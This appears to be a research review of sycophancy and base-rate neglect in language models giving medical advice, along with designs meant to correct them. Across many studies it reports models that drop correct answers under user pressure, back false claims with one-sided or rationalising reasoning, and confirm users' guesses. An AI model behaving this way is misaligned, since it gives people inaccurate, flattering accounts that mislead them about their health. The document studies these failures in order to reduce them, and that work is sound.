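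Positive testing is often sensible, and *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* explains that it comes close to the most informative strategy when the thing in question is rare. Asking the user with the headache about seizures is a good positive test for a tumour. With the likelihood ratio of 41 from the British records, a yes would raise the probability of a tumour from 0.5 percent to about 17 percent, if the seizure and the waking pain are independent evidence. Asking about nausea is also a positive test, but plenty of people with migraine would say yes too, so it would be a mistake to count that answer as strong support for a tumour.

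Jhaveri and colleagues' number puzzles measure positive testing in language models, but the model in those puzzles tests its own guess instead of a user's. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*. They read 240 answers in which two reasoning models had supported a user's false claim. In 43 percent of them, the reasoning favoured supporting evidence, left out contrary evidence or misrepresented the facts. However, half of the 240 prompts were requests for a piece of writing in support of the claim, so some of the one-sidedness came from following the user's instructions.

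### The name or the speaker?

If models give too much weight to any hypothesis in the prompt, it shouldn't matter much who stated it. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, tested this by removing the speaker. Six open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions, read an inserted passage and answered again. The passage usually repeated the wrong answer that the model had found most plausible, in six lines such as "The answer is B." The table shows how often the models abandoned a correct answer.

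| Inserted passage | Correct answers abandoned, % |
|---|---|
| Request to double-check | 10.3 |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7 |
| An answer option that doesn't exist | 15.2 |
| Wrong answer, no speaker | 66.5 |
| Wrong answer from "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on | 57.4 |
| Wrong answer from named people, in a chatty style | 66.8 |
| Wrong answer from a panel of expert professors | 79.4 |

Most of the effect remained when the suggestion had no speaker. When the models switched to the suggested wrong answer, the average probability they gave it rose from about 6 percent to 92 percent. Repeating the correct answer had a similar effect, correcting 63 percent of the models' mistakes.

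Hu and Qu suspect that models treat the repeated text as evidence. Two of the models abandoned 97 percent of their correct answers when the text had no label, and 52 percent when Hu and Qu labelled it as an unrelated random string. The label reduced the text's influence, but the models still gave it far too much weight.

This is the best evidence that naming a possibility can account for much of the effect by itself, but "The answer is B" is an assertion, and the headache user only asks a question. The model may also associate the inserted text with the user because it arrives in a prompt, even when no speaker is mentioned.

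Two other experiments also suggest that the speaker isn't the main cause. In *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026), all five models deferred to an authority's wrong claim more often when it came after the question than when it came before, although the wording and speaker were the same. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which studied models that handle both images and text, found that a bare statement of the wrong answer was more persuasive than an appeal to authority or an expression of belief.

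But the speaker does matter somewhat. Atwell and colleagues found that every model they tested shifted more for a user's opinion than for a third party's. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that "I believe" swayed models more than "They believe" and caused larger changes in the deeper layers, which come later in a model's computation. They also report that a user's claimed authority had no influence because the models didn't represent it internally. That lack of influence can't be true of all models, since other researchers have found large effects of claimed expertise.

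### Claims that are hard to check

A model may also accept a suggestion because it can't detect the error in it. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) tested eight models with 13 kinds of pressure. The models almost always stuck to well-established facts, but on puzzles they adopted the user's wrong answer more often when refuting that answer required more clues. The kind of pressure made little difference, though emotional appeals worked slightly less well than plain repetition.

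By this account, the headache question is difficult because nothing in the user's message rules out a tumour, and the best argument against one is the base rate, which the model has to supply.

*Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) distinguishes "true sycophancy", in which a model gives up an answer it knows, from "uninformed deference", in which it did not know the answer. Uninformed deference accounted for 41 to 42 percent of all trials with a Llama model. With a GPT model, it accounted for only 14 to 15 percent, slightly less than true sycophancy (17 to 19 percent). Two models can therefore agree with users equally often for different reasons. Better medical knowledge would help with uninformed deference but not necessarily with true sycophancy.

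In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) provide a way to estimate how much of the problem comes from missing knowledge. They gave five open models 500 medical questions, each paired with a false claim checked by a doctor. The user made the claim either in the opening message or after the model had answered correctly. In half of the 1.2 million trials, the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before the conversation) contained the correct answer.

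When the user's claim was in the opening message, supplying the correct answer cut the rate at which models accepted the claim from 3.7 to 1.3 percent. When the claim came later, the rate fell only from 7.8 to 6.3 percent. Missing knowledge could therefore explain most of the failures in opening messages, but few of the later ones, because by then the models had already shown that they knew the answer.

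Citing several fake sources also had opposite effects at the two points, raising the rate from 2.0 to 3.1 percent in opening messages but lowering it from 8.7 to 5.7 percent after the model had answered. This may be because the models' written reasoning included closer checks of fake evidence when it challenged an existing answer. When models gave way after answering, their reasoning had often returned to their own earlier answer. Manoranjan and colleagues observed a similar response to vague doubt.

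Overrating a disease that the user names in the opening message may therefore be a separate failure from abandoning a diagnosis when the user pushes back. The headache user's question can cause only the first, while most sycophancy experiments measure the second. It remains unsettled which is more common, since Ping and colleagues note that an earlier study using the same source of questions found more sycophancy when the false claim came first.

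### Accepting what the question assumes

People in conversation usually accept what a question takes for granted. Someone who is asked "When did you stop smoking?" will answer with a year, accepting that they once smoked. This habit is called accommodation, and a model that has learned it will go along with an assumption even if it has no tendency to flatter. Manoranjan and colleagues cite Cheng and colleagues (2026), who found that models accommodate users' assumptions instead of challenging them.

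Accommodation predicts that a model will agree more when the wording takes a claim more firmly for granted. Sathyanathan and colleagues tested this with about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge. They worded each claim in five ways that presupposed it increasingly strongly: a neutral question, a hint of belief, a mention of supposed evidence, a request for an article supporting the claim, and a demand for one. Agreement rose with the strength of the presupposition for both true and false claims.

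Models with reasoning switched on were only 2 to 11 percentage points more accurate overall. They still failed to challenge 26 to 42 percent of the false claims, and 37 to 70 percent at the strongest level. They also gave fewer neutral answers, so their mistakes sounded more certain.

These results don't isolate accommodation, because a firmer presupposition also shows that the user believes the claim more firmly. At the top two levels, the task also changes from answering a question to writing a text, and a model that writes the requested article may just be following instructions. Botas and colleagues found the same rise when users assigned tasks that took a claim for granted.

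Accommodation probably explains models' answers to the Reddit questions about treating an assumed disease better than it explains their answers to the headache question. "How do I treat my lymphoma?" presupposes that the user has lymphoma, while "Could this headache be a brain tumour?" presupposes only that a tumour is worth considering, which is true.

### Agreement learned in training

Many researchers blame sycophancy on preference training, the part of post-training that rewards the answers human raters prefer. If they are right, models should show little sycophancy before preference training and much more after it.

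Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using three open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. The first copy had only learned to predict text. The second had also gone through instruction tuning, in which a model learns from example requests paired with good answers. The table gives sycophancy scores in percent. "Gives up correct answer" covers maths and medical questions on which the user pushes back, "shares user's opinion" covers questions that offer the model two positions, and "social" covers flattering or evasive replies to people seeking advice.

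| Test | Model | Text prediction only | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Shares user's opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
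| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Social | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Instruction tuning made a much larger difference on the opinion and social tests. On the first test, which is the closest to diagnosis, all three models scored worst before any post-training. Perhaps they had learned that when somebody asserts an answer in a text, it is often accepted later on, which would fit Hu and Qu's results. The scores from before post-training are less reliable, though, because models at that stage produce a lot of incoherent text, which the researchers had to discard.

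Yang and colleagues also looked for the source in the training data. They found a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes agreeing answers from disagreeing ones, and measured how strongly each dataset triggered it. For every model, the four datasets that triggered it most strongly came from instruction tuning. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove those datasets caused the behaviour.

The results weaken the usual account but don't rule out a role for human preferences. Developers often use existing chatbots to write the examples for instruction tuning, so a new model can pick up the effects of an older model's preference training. These are also small models with published training recipes, and a company that trains on ratings from millions of users might get a different result.

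### Reasoning towards the user's answer

A model that reasons before answering might use the extra steps to check the user's suggestion or to build a case for it. Ping and colleagues cite Christophe and colleagues (2026) for evidence that models can use their reasoning to rationalise a wrong medical suggestion when the user claims authority. If the reasoning only justifies a decision the model has already made, the decision should be detectable before the reasoning starts, and changing the reasoning shouldn't change the answer.

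Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, found evidence for the first prediction. They gave three small models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that an expert favours answer A. They then trained a probe, a classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to predict whether the model would switch to the hinted answer. Before the model wrote any reasoning, the probe predicted this about as well as GPT-5 nano did after reading the full reasoning.

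Duszenko (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Duszenko gave four small reasoning models conversations in which the user shared a personal worry and then suggested a wrong answer to a science question. The models could usually answer the questions correctly without the conversation. To find the sentences that committed a model to the user's answer, Duszenko had the model finish its reasoning 20 times from just before each sentence and 20 times from just after. A sentence counted as a "sycophantic anchor" if it lowered the share of correct final answers by at least 50 percentage points.

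In one example, the user's grandmother had lost her village to a tsunami, and the user suggested tidal waves as the answer to a question about the edges of tectonic plates. The model was heading for the correct answer, earthquakes and volcanoes, but in its fifth sentence it mentioned the village and leaned towards tidal waves. In the model that Duszenko examined most closely, 41 percent of the anchors contained plausible but false reasoning. In another 22 percent, the model treated the user's suggestion as a requirement to satisfy instead of a hypothesis to test.

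Duszenko's probes were only 55 to 68 percent accurate at the end of the prompt, against 50 percent for guessing, and 73 to 78 percent accurate at the anchor sentence. Duszenko concludes that the bias is not already set by the end of the prompt, but 68 percent is well above chance. The probes were also simpler than Mirtaheri and Belkin's, and simple probes can miss information. Mirtaheri and Belkin's success doesn't prove that the answer was already set, either. A model is more likely to switch when it is uncertain, so a probe that detected only uncertainty could also predict switching. The two results are compatible if the prompt creates an initial bias that the reasoning then strengthens or corrects.

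The second prediction fails because reasoning can change an answer. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), three models included a particular expected element in over 99 percent of their normal answers. When the researchers inserted a hint against it into the reasoning, that share fell by 73 to 92 percentage points. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning generally reduced sycophancy, but that in some cases the model defended the user's view with one-sided arguments or faulty calculations. Users may find those cases harder to spot than plain agreement, because the answer comes with an argument.

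### What agreement does to the user

Whatever the cause, a model's agreement can leave the user overconfident, and Batista and Griffiths prove that this can happen even to an ideal Bayesian. Their argument has five steps, in which *h* stands for any hypothesis, *h*\* for the one the user names, and *d* for data.

1. The user sees some initial data *d*₀ and gives each hypothesis the probability p(*h* | *d*₀). The user then names one hypothesis, *h*\*, chosen at random according to those probabilities.
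2. An unbiased chatbot ignores *h*\* and returns examples of how the world really is. With enough examples, the user's beliefs settle on the truth, provided that the truth is among the hypotheses.
3. A sycophantic chatbot instead draws its example *d*₁ from p(*d* | *h*\*), the examples one would expect if *h*\* were true.
4. The user doesn't know this and updates as usual, multiplying p(*h* | *d*₀) by p(*d*₁ | *h*) and rescaling. Averaged over all the hypotheses that users might name and all the examples they might receive, the new probability of each hypothesis equals the old one, p(*h* | *d*₀). As a group, users have learned nothing.
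5. Each individual keeps receiving examples that fit *h*\*, so their own belief in *h*\* heads towards certainty.

Suppose 100 people each think there is a 10 percent chance that a tumour is causing their headache and a 90 percent chance that it is migraine. Ten of them ask about a tumour and 90 about migraine, and the chatbot sends each person evidence typical of the disease they named. Eventually, ten people are almost certain they have a tumour and 90 are almost certain they don't. The average estimate of the chance of a tumour is still 10 percent, but nobody has learned anything about their own headache.

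The first step favours the chatbot, because in practice people often ask about the disease they fear most, even if they think it unlikely. If 50 of the 100 people asked about a tumour, the group's average belief in a tumour would rise from 10 percent towards 50 percent, further from the truth than it started.

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a version of Wason's puzzle. Everyone started with 2-4-6, and the hidden rule was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule and rated the chance that their guess was right from 0 to 100. Between rounds, GPT-5.1 gave them another triple. In three versions of the experiment, the researchers told it to confirm the participant's guess, to contradict it, or to use random triples of even numbers from a prepared list. Every triple in these versions fitted the hidden rule. In the default version,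 they gave it no instructions about how to choose.

| How GPT-5.1 chose the triples | Found the rule, % | Average change in confidence, points |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5 | −56.8 |
| Contradicting the guess | 14.1 | −20.6 |
| Confirming the guess | 8.4 | +9.5 |
| Default | 5.9 | +5.4 |

In a fifth group, the chatbot praised people's thinking, and 11.8 percent found the rule. The default chatbot's results were statistically equivalent to those of the chatbot that deliberately confirmed people's guesses. People who saw random triples found the rule five times as often as those with the default chatbot. Their confidence also fell sharply, which was appropriate because most of them were still wrong.

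When the chatbot confirmed people's guesses, 8.4 percent found the rule, compared with 14.1 percent when it contradicted them. That difference could be due to chance, but the difference in confidence was large and clear, and it held among people who never found the rule. The figures for random triples are less certain than they look, because 16.1 percent of that group left without giving a final rating, compared with 1.8 percent of the group whose guesses were confirmed.

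The puzzle also suits the theory unusually well because a typical first guess, such as "even numbers going up by two", is narrower than the real rule. Klayman and Ha identified this as the situation in which positive testing misleads people. Diagnosis is less extreme, since the answer to a question about a tumour can count against one. But a chatbot creates much the same problem if it gives the headache user a list of tumour symptoms and most of them are also symptoms of migraine. The user can tick off several and feel surer of a tumour, although those symptoms fit migraine just as well.

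## Can prompts and system design bring the base rate back?

Developers can try to correct these errors without retraining the model. The smallest change is to reword the prompt. The largest is to have separate software calculate the probabilities and use the language model only for the conversation.

### Rewording the request

One option is to ask for a full differential diagnosis before revealing what the user suspects, so that the suspicion can't influence the list. For example, the model ranks the possible causes of "two weeks of headaches, worst on waking" before the prompt mentions that the user is worried about a tumour.

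The order alone gives little protection, though. In the study by Manoranjan and colleagues, models often abandoned a ranking they had already written. In the study by Ping and colleagues, models accepted more false claims when the claims came after their answer than when they came in the opening message. For the remedy to work, the software probably has to keep the first estimate and limit how far the user's suspicion can move it, for example by multiplying the odds of a tumour by 3 instead of asking the model for a fresh answer.

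Telling the model to disregard the suspicion is riskier than withholding it. Jhang tested a similar instruction using known outcomes instead of suspected diseases. Models estimated how likely an outcome was, either without knowing what had happened or after being told that it had occurred and to ignore that fact. Gemini 3.8 Flash overcorrected, giving estimates about 2 percentage points below its uninformed ones on its low reasoning setting and about 4 points below on high.

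Stating the prevalence in the prompt means the model doesn't have to recall it. On Jhang's structured problems, all six model configurations, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, came close to the correct answers without any special prompting. But when the numbers appeared in short stories, four models answering without a reasoning mode were wrong by an average of 11 to 26 points, while the reasoning model gpt-oss-120b was wrong by less than 0.1. Someone also has to supply the right prevalence, which most users with a headache don't know.

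Natural frequencies make people considerably more accurate, but the evidence that they do the same for models is weaker. On the structured problems, models had almost no room to improve in either format. In a later test of four models, Jhang found that 31 percent of replies repeated a number from the problem when it used percentages, compared with 5 percent when it used counts. But reducing these repeats doesn't guarantee better answers. Asking for answers on a scale from 0 to 13 instead of 0 to 100 almost eliminated the repeats but increased the average error by 7 to 8 points.

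Another prompt tells the model to argue against its leading diagnosis, which should counter the habit of looking only for evidence that fits. In 1984, the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston proposed "considering the opposite" as a corrective for human judgment. *MoBayes* tests related prompts on GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model. The model questioned 100 simulated patients in each of three settings. Two settings used synthetic patient records from DDXPlus, with different software playing the patient in each. The third used exam-style cases from the AgentClinic benchmark. The table shows how often the model's first diagnosis was correct.

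| Prompt | DDXPlus, first simulator, % | DDXPlus, second simulator, % | AgentClinic, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| List a differential, with findings for and against each disease | 42 | 37 | 40 |
| Reason step by step | 52 | 41 | 71 |
| State probabilities and update them with likelihood ratios | 60 | 41 | 63 |

Asking for Bayesian reasoning gave the best result in only one of the three settings. The differential prompt did worst in all of them, and with the second simulator the model committed to a diagnosis for only 9 of the 100 patients. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of asking for evidence against a diagnosis, because the step-by-step prompt also asked for evidence against the leading candidates. These patients also didn't push a diagnosis of their own, so a prompt that did poorly here might still help with a user who does.

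### Asking for several estimates

People can sometimes improve a guess by making a second one and averaging the two. Jhang's November 2026 study adapts this to language models by asking for five weighted estimates and averaging them. In one example, GPT-6.1 Sol estimated how likely it was that a keen hiker who keeps a notebook of birds drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. Its direct answer was 2 percent. Its five estimates ranged from 0.5 to 5 percent, and their weighted average was 1.9 percent.

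The method made no practical difference there, and it often made answers worse on problems that require Bayes' rule. The next table shows the average error of four models, in percentage points. The framing problems described two groups by either their successes or their failures and asked for the combined success rate.

| Request | Bayes problems | Framing problems |
|---|---|---|
| One direct estimate | 5.1 | 7.9 |
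| Work through the arithmetic | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Several estimates | 7.8 | 0.1 |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.5 | 2.1 |

Asking the model to weight its estimates added 2.75 points to the error on the Bayes problems. Using those weights instead of a plain average of the same estimates changed the error by only 0.05 points, so almost all of the harm came from the request itself. Five guesses in one reply also aren't independent, because the model writes each one with the earlier ones in its context.

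Whether giving several estimates reduced anchoring depended on the model. On a scale where 0 means ignoring an irrelevant number and 1 means following it completely, Qwen3 8B's score fell from 0.95 to 0.34, while gpt-oss-120b's rose from 0.04 to 0.20.

Whether working through the arithmetic helps also depends on the wording. In a separate set of prose problems, Jhang told models to write down a prior, a shift for the evidence and a final estimate, and not to copy the background percentages. This reduced the average error of Nemotron 3.5, a large open model, from 24 to 17 points but increased GPT-4o mini's from 16 to 25.

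### Warning the model about bias

A developer might prefer one general instruction that covers every bias. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. For judgment problems, the instruction told the model to think carefully, use only the objective facts and evaluate all the options fairly.

Warnings of this kind substantially reduced the habit of choosing whichever option came first, improving the score for ignoring position by 40.5 percent. But accuracy fell by 4.4 percent on the judgment problems, which cover base rate neglect, anchoring, sunk costs and many other biases. We can't infer the effect on base rate neglect from that average, because the effect varied by bias. Framing errors tended to improve, while some errors about money got worse.

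"Accuracy" here also means agreement with the model's own answer to a version of the problem without the biasing detail. In one problem, the model has to estimate the chance that a project will fail, and the detail is that another company's similar diagnostic device recently failed. That failure is weak evidence, so it is reasonable for the model to change its estimate somewhat. The warning could also change an answer for reasons unrelated to bias. The result is a good reason to distrust generic warnings, but it doesn't establish that they make base rate neglect worse.

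Huang and colleagues also intervened inside the two open models while they were running, a method called activation steering. They compared the models' internal activity on prompts that encouraged a mental shortcut and prompts that discouraged it, averaged the difference, and subtracted a multiple of it:

new activity = old activity − strength × average difference

This reduced biased answers on the judgment problems by 28 percent. Llama's general abilities barely declined, but Qwen's scores fell by an average of 19 points across 25 other benchmarks. Subtracting the learned patterns worked only 1.6 percent better than subtracting a random pattern, so most of the improvement may have come from disturbing the model rather than from removing a specific bias.

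### Questioning the user before settling on a cause

A more ambitious design controls the whole conversation. *LLM-as-an-Investigator* (Marozzo and Liò, 2026) describes a system for diagnosing mechanical, electrical and hydraulic faults that treats the user's explanation as one candidate cause to check. For example, it treats "The pump hums but does not start" as an observation and "I think the non-return valve is faulty" as a conjecture, which can join the list of causes but doesn't count as evidence for any of them.

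The system makes separate calls to a language model for each role, and proceeds as follows:

1. An interviewer asks the user one question at a time and proposes a diagnosis.
2. An investigator lists possible causes from the original problem description, gives each a plausibility weight, and adjusts the weights as it goes through the user's answers.
3. Before the investigator considers each answer, a critic names a finding that would weaken the leading cause.
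4. If the interviewer and investigator disagree, the critic asks the user something that would distinguish their diagnoses. If they agree, it looks for a rival cause that nobody has tested yet.
5. The interviewer's diagnosis stands unless the investigator can cite an observation that favours a different one, and a further check confirms it.

Marozzo and Liò tested the system with Gemini 3.8 Flash on 100 solved cases from technical forums, with a simulated user answering the questions. They scored each diagnosis from 0 to 100 for how closely it matched the reported cause. The system averaged 79.2, compared with 67.3 for a direct answer and 72.8 for a simpler prompt that let the model reason and ask questions. The uncertainty ranges for the system and the simpler prompt overlap. Removing the critic lowered the system's score to 74.0. This is the best evidence here that asking for the case against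 a diagnosis helps a model.

The test with misleading users was much smaller. Marozzo and Liò took 10 cases and added a plausible but wrong explanation in the user's voice. The average score fell from 80 to 76, and exactly correct diagnoses fell from six to five. The system chose the user's wrong cause twice, but with so few cases, the true rate of this error could be anywhere from about 3 to 56 percent. They didn't test any other method with the same misleading users, so we can't tell whether the elaborate procedure performed better than a simple prompt would have.

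The procedure also doesn't require the model to find out how common each cause is. The starting weights are the model's impressions of plausibility. A cause that the investigator adds later gets a weight of 0.15, whether it is common or rare. For a brain tumour in the headache example, that would be 150 times the base rate. A single answer can favour one cause over another by a factor of at most two, so even a seizure, which has a likelihood ratio of 41, would count as weak evidence.

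These weights have little influence on the final diagnosis, and switching off the updates lowered the system's score by only 0.7 points. The system is better seen as a way to avoid treating the user's conjecture as fact than as a way to restore the base rate. It may even discount the conjecture too much, because a conjecture can be real evidence, as when a woman recognises that her urinary infection has come back.

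### Calculating outside the language model

*MoBayes* goes further and takes diagnosis away from the language model, which turns the patient's words into structured findings and phrases the next question. A separate program, the Bayesian engine, stores a prior probability for each disease and the probability of each finding in people who have that disease. The engine does all the calculation and never shows the language model its current probabilities.

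At each turn, the engine chooses the question that it expects to reduce its uncertainty the most. The language model then reports the patient's answer along with a confidence *c*, which is 1 for a clear "yes" and 0.5 for "I think so". The engine updates every disease with the same rule and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

new probability ∝ old probability × [*c* × P(answer | disease) + (1 − *c*)]

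In the headache example, the prior for a tumour is 0.1 percent. Pain that is worst on waking occurs in half of patients with tumours and a tenth of the others. After a clear "yes", multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005 for a tumour and 0.999 × 0.1 = 0.0999 for everything else. Rescaling gives a tumour 0.5 percent, as before. If the user only thinks the pain is worst on waking, the bracket becomes 0.75 for a tumour and 0.55 for everything else, and the probability of a tumour rises only to 0.14 percent.

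The user's question, "Could it be a tumour?", isn't a finding in such a table, so by design it doesn't affect the result. A developer could change this by adding "suspects a tumour" as a finding with a likelihood ratio of 3. Filbry and colleagues found that reasoning models can do calculations like this without tools, so the engine's main advantage is that it applies an explicit prior the same way every time.

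With GPT-5.4 nano handling the conversation, the engine's first diagnosis was correct for 82 and 81 percent of patients in the two DDXPlus settings, far more than with any of the prompts. In the AgentClinic setting it was correct for 70 percent, about the same as with step-by-step reasoning. The next table shows the percentage of correct first diagnoses in a smaller DDXPlus test, split into three groups by how common the diseases are.

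| Diseases | Patients | Engine with GPT-5.4 nano, % | GPT-5.4 alone, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 most common | 20 | 90 | 55 |
| 17 in the middle | 17 | 71 | 71 |
| 16 rarest | 13 | 69 | 54 |
| All | 50 | 78 | 60 |

*MoBayes* describes a sharp decline for GPT-5.4 on rare diseases, but by this measure the model did equally well on common and rare ones. The decline appears only among patients for whom it committed to a diagnosis, where its accuracy was 60 percent for common diseases and 50 percent for rare ones. The engine's lead on rare diseases is two patients. The engine's results also vary between experiments. It scored 90 percent on common diseases here, but 70 percent in another test with the same language model and type of prior.

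### Which prior does the engine use?

The researchers attribute the engine's performance on rare diseases partly to likelihood tables that are "prevalence-agnostic". The tables are, but so is any correct likelihood, because prevalence belongs in the prior.

For DDXPlus, the engine's prior for each disease is that disease's share of about a million training records, and the most common disease has roughly 200 times the share of the rarest. For AgentClinic, the engine gives every disease the same prior, so it uses no base rates.

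*MoBayes* reports that overall accuracy stayed at 70 percent when the DDXPlus prior was replaced with equal probabilities. Accuracy rose from 62 to 77 percent on the rarest diseases, fell from 76 to 65 percent on the middle group, and didn't change on the most common group. Using a separate prior for each age group and sex raised overall accuracy to 74 percent, a difference of two patients.

The base rate made so little difference because the engine asks at least 12 questions before it commits to a diagnosis. Four independent findings that each favour a rare disease by 4 to 1 multiply its odds by 256, enough to overcome a 200-fold disadvantage. A one-sentence message to a chatbot about a headache provides far less evidence, so the prior would largely determine the answer. The high scores on DDXPlus are therefore weak evidence that the design corrects base rate neglect, even though the formula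 gives the prior its full weight.

The engine also had an information advantage on DDXPlus, because its tables came from the same collection as the test patients. To remove that advantage, the researchers had GPT-5.4 write the tables for 18 diseases and generate the patients. Small models did better with the engine than alone, but not as well as larger models. GPT-5.4 nano got 52 percent right alone and 70 percent with the engine, while GPT-5.4 alone got 72 percent. In a similar test with Google's models, a small Gemini got 62 percent alone and 64 percent with the engine, while a larger one got 70 percent.

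Even this comparison favours the engine in one respect. The engine assumes that findings are independent once the disease is known, and the researchers generated the simulated patients' findings that way. In real patients, symptoms such as nausea and vomiting often occur together, and an engine that counts them as separate evidence will become too confident.

### The cost of doing it properly

Both systems take more of the user's time. The fault-finding system asked an average of 5.2 questions. In a sample conversation from *MoBayes*, a patient with chest pain answered 15 questions, including one about the colour of a rash they didn't have, before the engine diagnosed a collapsed lung. Ten technically trained people who tried Marozzo and Liò's system rated its speed 3.0 out of 5, compared with 4.8 for direct answers, though they still preferred the system overall. A worried person using a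 phone may be less patient. But the extra questions need not cost the developer more. Each MoBayes consultation with GPT-5.4 nano cost about 1.4 cents, compared with 19.6 cents for GPT-5.4 alone.

Good tables are harder to obtain. When the engine used GPT-5.4's table to diagnose patients generated by Gemini, its accuracy fell from 70 to 52 percent, and the reverse swap lowered it from 64 to 42 percent. Many findings in one model's patients had no match in the other's table. A prior also has to suit the people who use the system, and nobody has a reliable figure for how many chatbot users with headaches have tumours. A hospital can at least inspect and replace an explicit prior. But the engine can only diagnose diseases in its table, which had 49 entries for DDXPlus, and people ask chatbots about many things outside such a table.

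Ordinary users won't ask for natural frequencies or hide their own suspicions from the model, so developers would have to build these steps into the product. When a user with a headache asks about a tumour, the software could remove that question from the prompt, estimate the probabilities of possible causes from the symptoms and a suitable base rate, and then ask why the user suspects a tumour.

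The language model would still have to separate the user's suspicion from the symptoms, and it can make mistakes. In *MoBayes*, about half of the engine's wrong diagnoses involved repeated false findings, where the conversation produced a "yes" for symptoms the patient didn't have. A frightened user may also exaggerate whatever fits a tumour and play down the rest, as Zuo and colleagues' biased patients did. Deleting the word "tumour" wouldn't remove that bias, and a Bayesian engine would carry it into the result.

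## Can models be trained to weigh prior probabilities?

Prompts and added software leave the language model unchanged, but training can change how it responds to a suggested disease. To train it, the developer first needs a way to judge answers. Researchers have tried checking whether answers match the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian program, whether they are consistent with the model's own estimates, and whether they match the eventual outcomes of real questions. None of these experiments involved patients who name a disease, so they are only indirect evidence about the user with a headache.

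### Imitating an ideal Bayesian reasoner

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) trained models to recommend flights to a simulated user. The user had fixed but hidden preferences about departure time, duration, number of stops and price. In each of five rounds, the model saw three flights, recommended one and then learned which one the user wanted. A user who chose a cheap flight with two stops over an expensive direct one probably cared about price, but might instead have preferred more stops.

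A small program called the Bayesian Assistant solves the problem exactly:

1. It gives all 624 possible sets of preferences the same probability.
2. After each round, it applies Bayes' rule, raising the probability of the sets that fit the user's choice and lowering the rest.
3. It recommends the flight with the highest expected value to the user, given those probabilities.

The program picked the right flight 58 percent of the time after one round and 81 percent after five. People and untrained models learned much less from the user's choices. People went from 39 to 47 percent and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 45 to 51, while Gemma 2 9B stayed at 37 percent, barely better than guessing. Asking Gemma to reason step by step or giving it 30 rounds instead of five made little difference.

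Qiu and colleagues then trained three small models on example conversations. In one version, which they call oracle teaching, the assistant in the examples always recommended the flight the user wanted. In the other, Bayesian teaching, the examples contained the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations, including its mistakes. The table shows accuracy after five rounds.

| Model | Untrained, % | Trained on correct answers, % | Trained on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses, % |
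|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 61 | 76 |
| Llama 3 8B | 38 | 62 | 75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37 | 53 | 68 |

A model learns more from the Bayesian Assistant's guesses, even when they are wrong, than from the right answers, because the evidence supports those guesses. In the first round nobody could know the user's preferences, so a model that copies the right answer is learning to make a lucky guess. Medical training data has the same problem. If a patient with a headache turned out to have a tumour, a model trained on the final diagnosis learns to answer "tumour", even if 199 out of 200 patients with the same symptoms don't have one.

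However, models learn very little about base rates from the flight task, because the Bayesian Assistant starts by treating all preferences as equally common. (Other starting priors worked about as well.) This limitation showed when Qiu and colleagues had 500 people choose the flights. People's preferences are predictable, and most people like a cheap flight, so the untrained models did well from the start by relying on what is common, but then failed to improve. Models with Bayesian teaching improved from round to round but beat the untrained ones only in some model families.

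Training also made Gemma depend less on its own assumptions. Before Bayesian teaching, it did worse with simulated users whose preferences were far from those assumptions. Afterwards, the difference was much smaller. That is an advantage when every preference is equally common. In diagnosis, though, assumptions about how common each condition is serve as the base rates. A Bayesian teacher for medicine would need realistic priors, because one that gave tumours and migraine equal starting probabilities could train a model to ignore base rates.

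### What changed inside the model

A model could copy the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations without tracking anything like probabilities. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, looked for such tracking inside the trained versions of Gemma. The version trained with Bayesian teaching matched the Bayesian Assistant's recommendation 84 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the version trained on correct answers.

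The researchers used probes to read the models' beliefs about the user from their internal activity. The beliefs became readable in the middle layers, roughly 15 to 25 out of 42. Those in the model with Bayesian teaching were closer to the Bayesian Assistant's. Readable information doesn't necessarily influence the output, so the researchers also replaced part of the activity with a pattern typical of a different preference, such as a strong liking for low prices. They then checked whether the recommendation changed when it should have and stayed the same otherwise. The model with Bayesian teaching scored 77 percent on this test, and the other model scored 52 percent, which is close to chance. A random pattern of the same strength hardly affected the recommendations.

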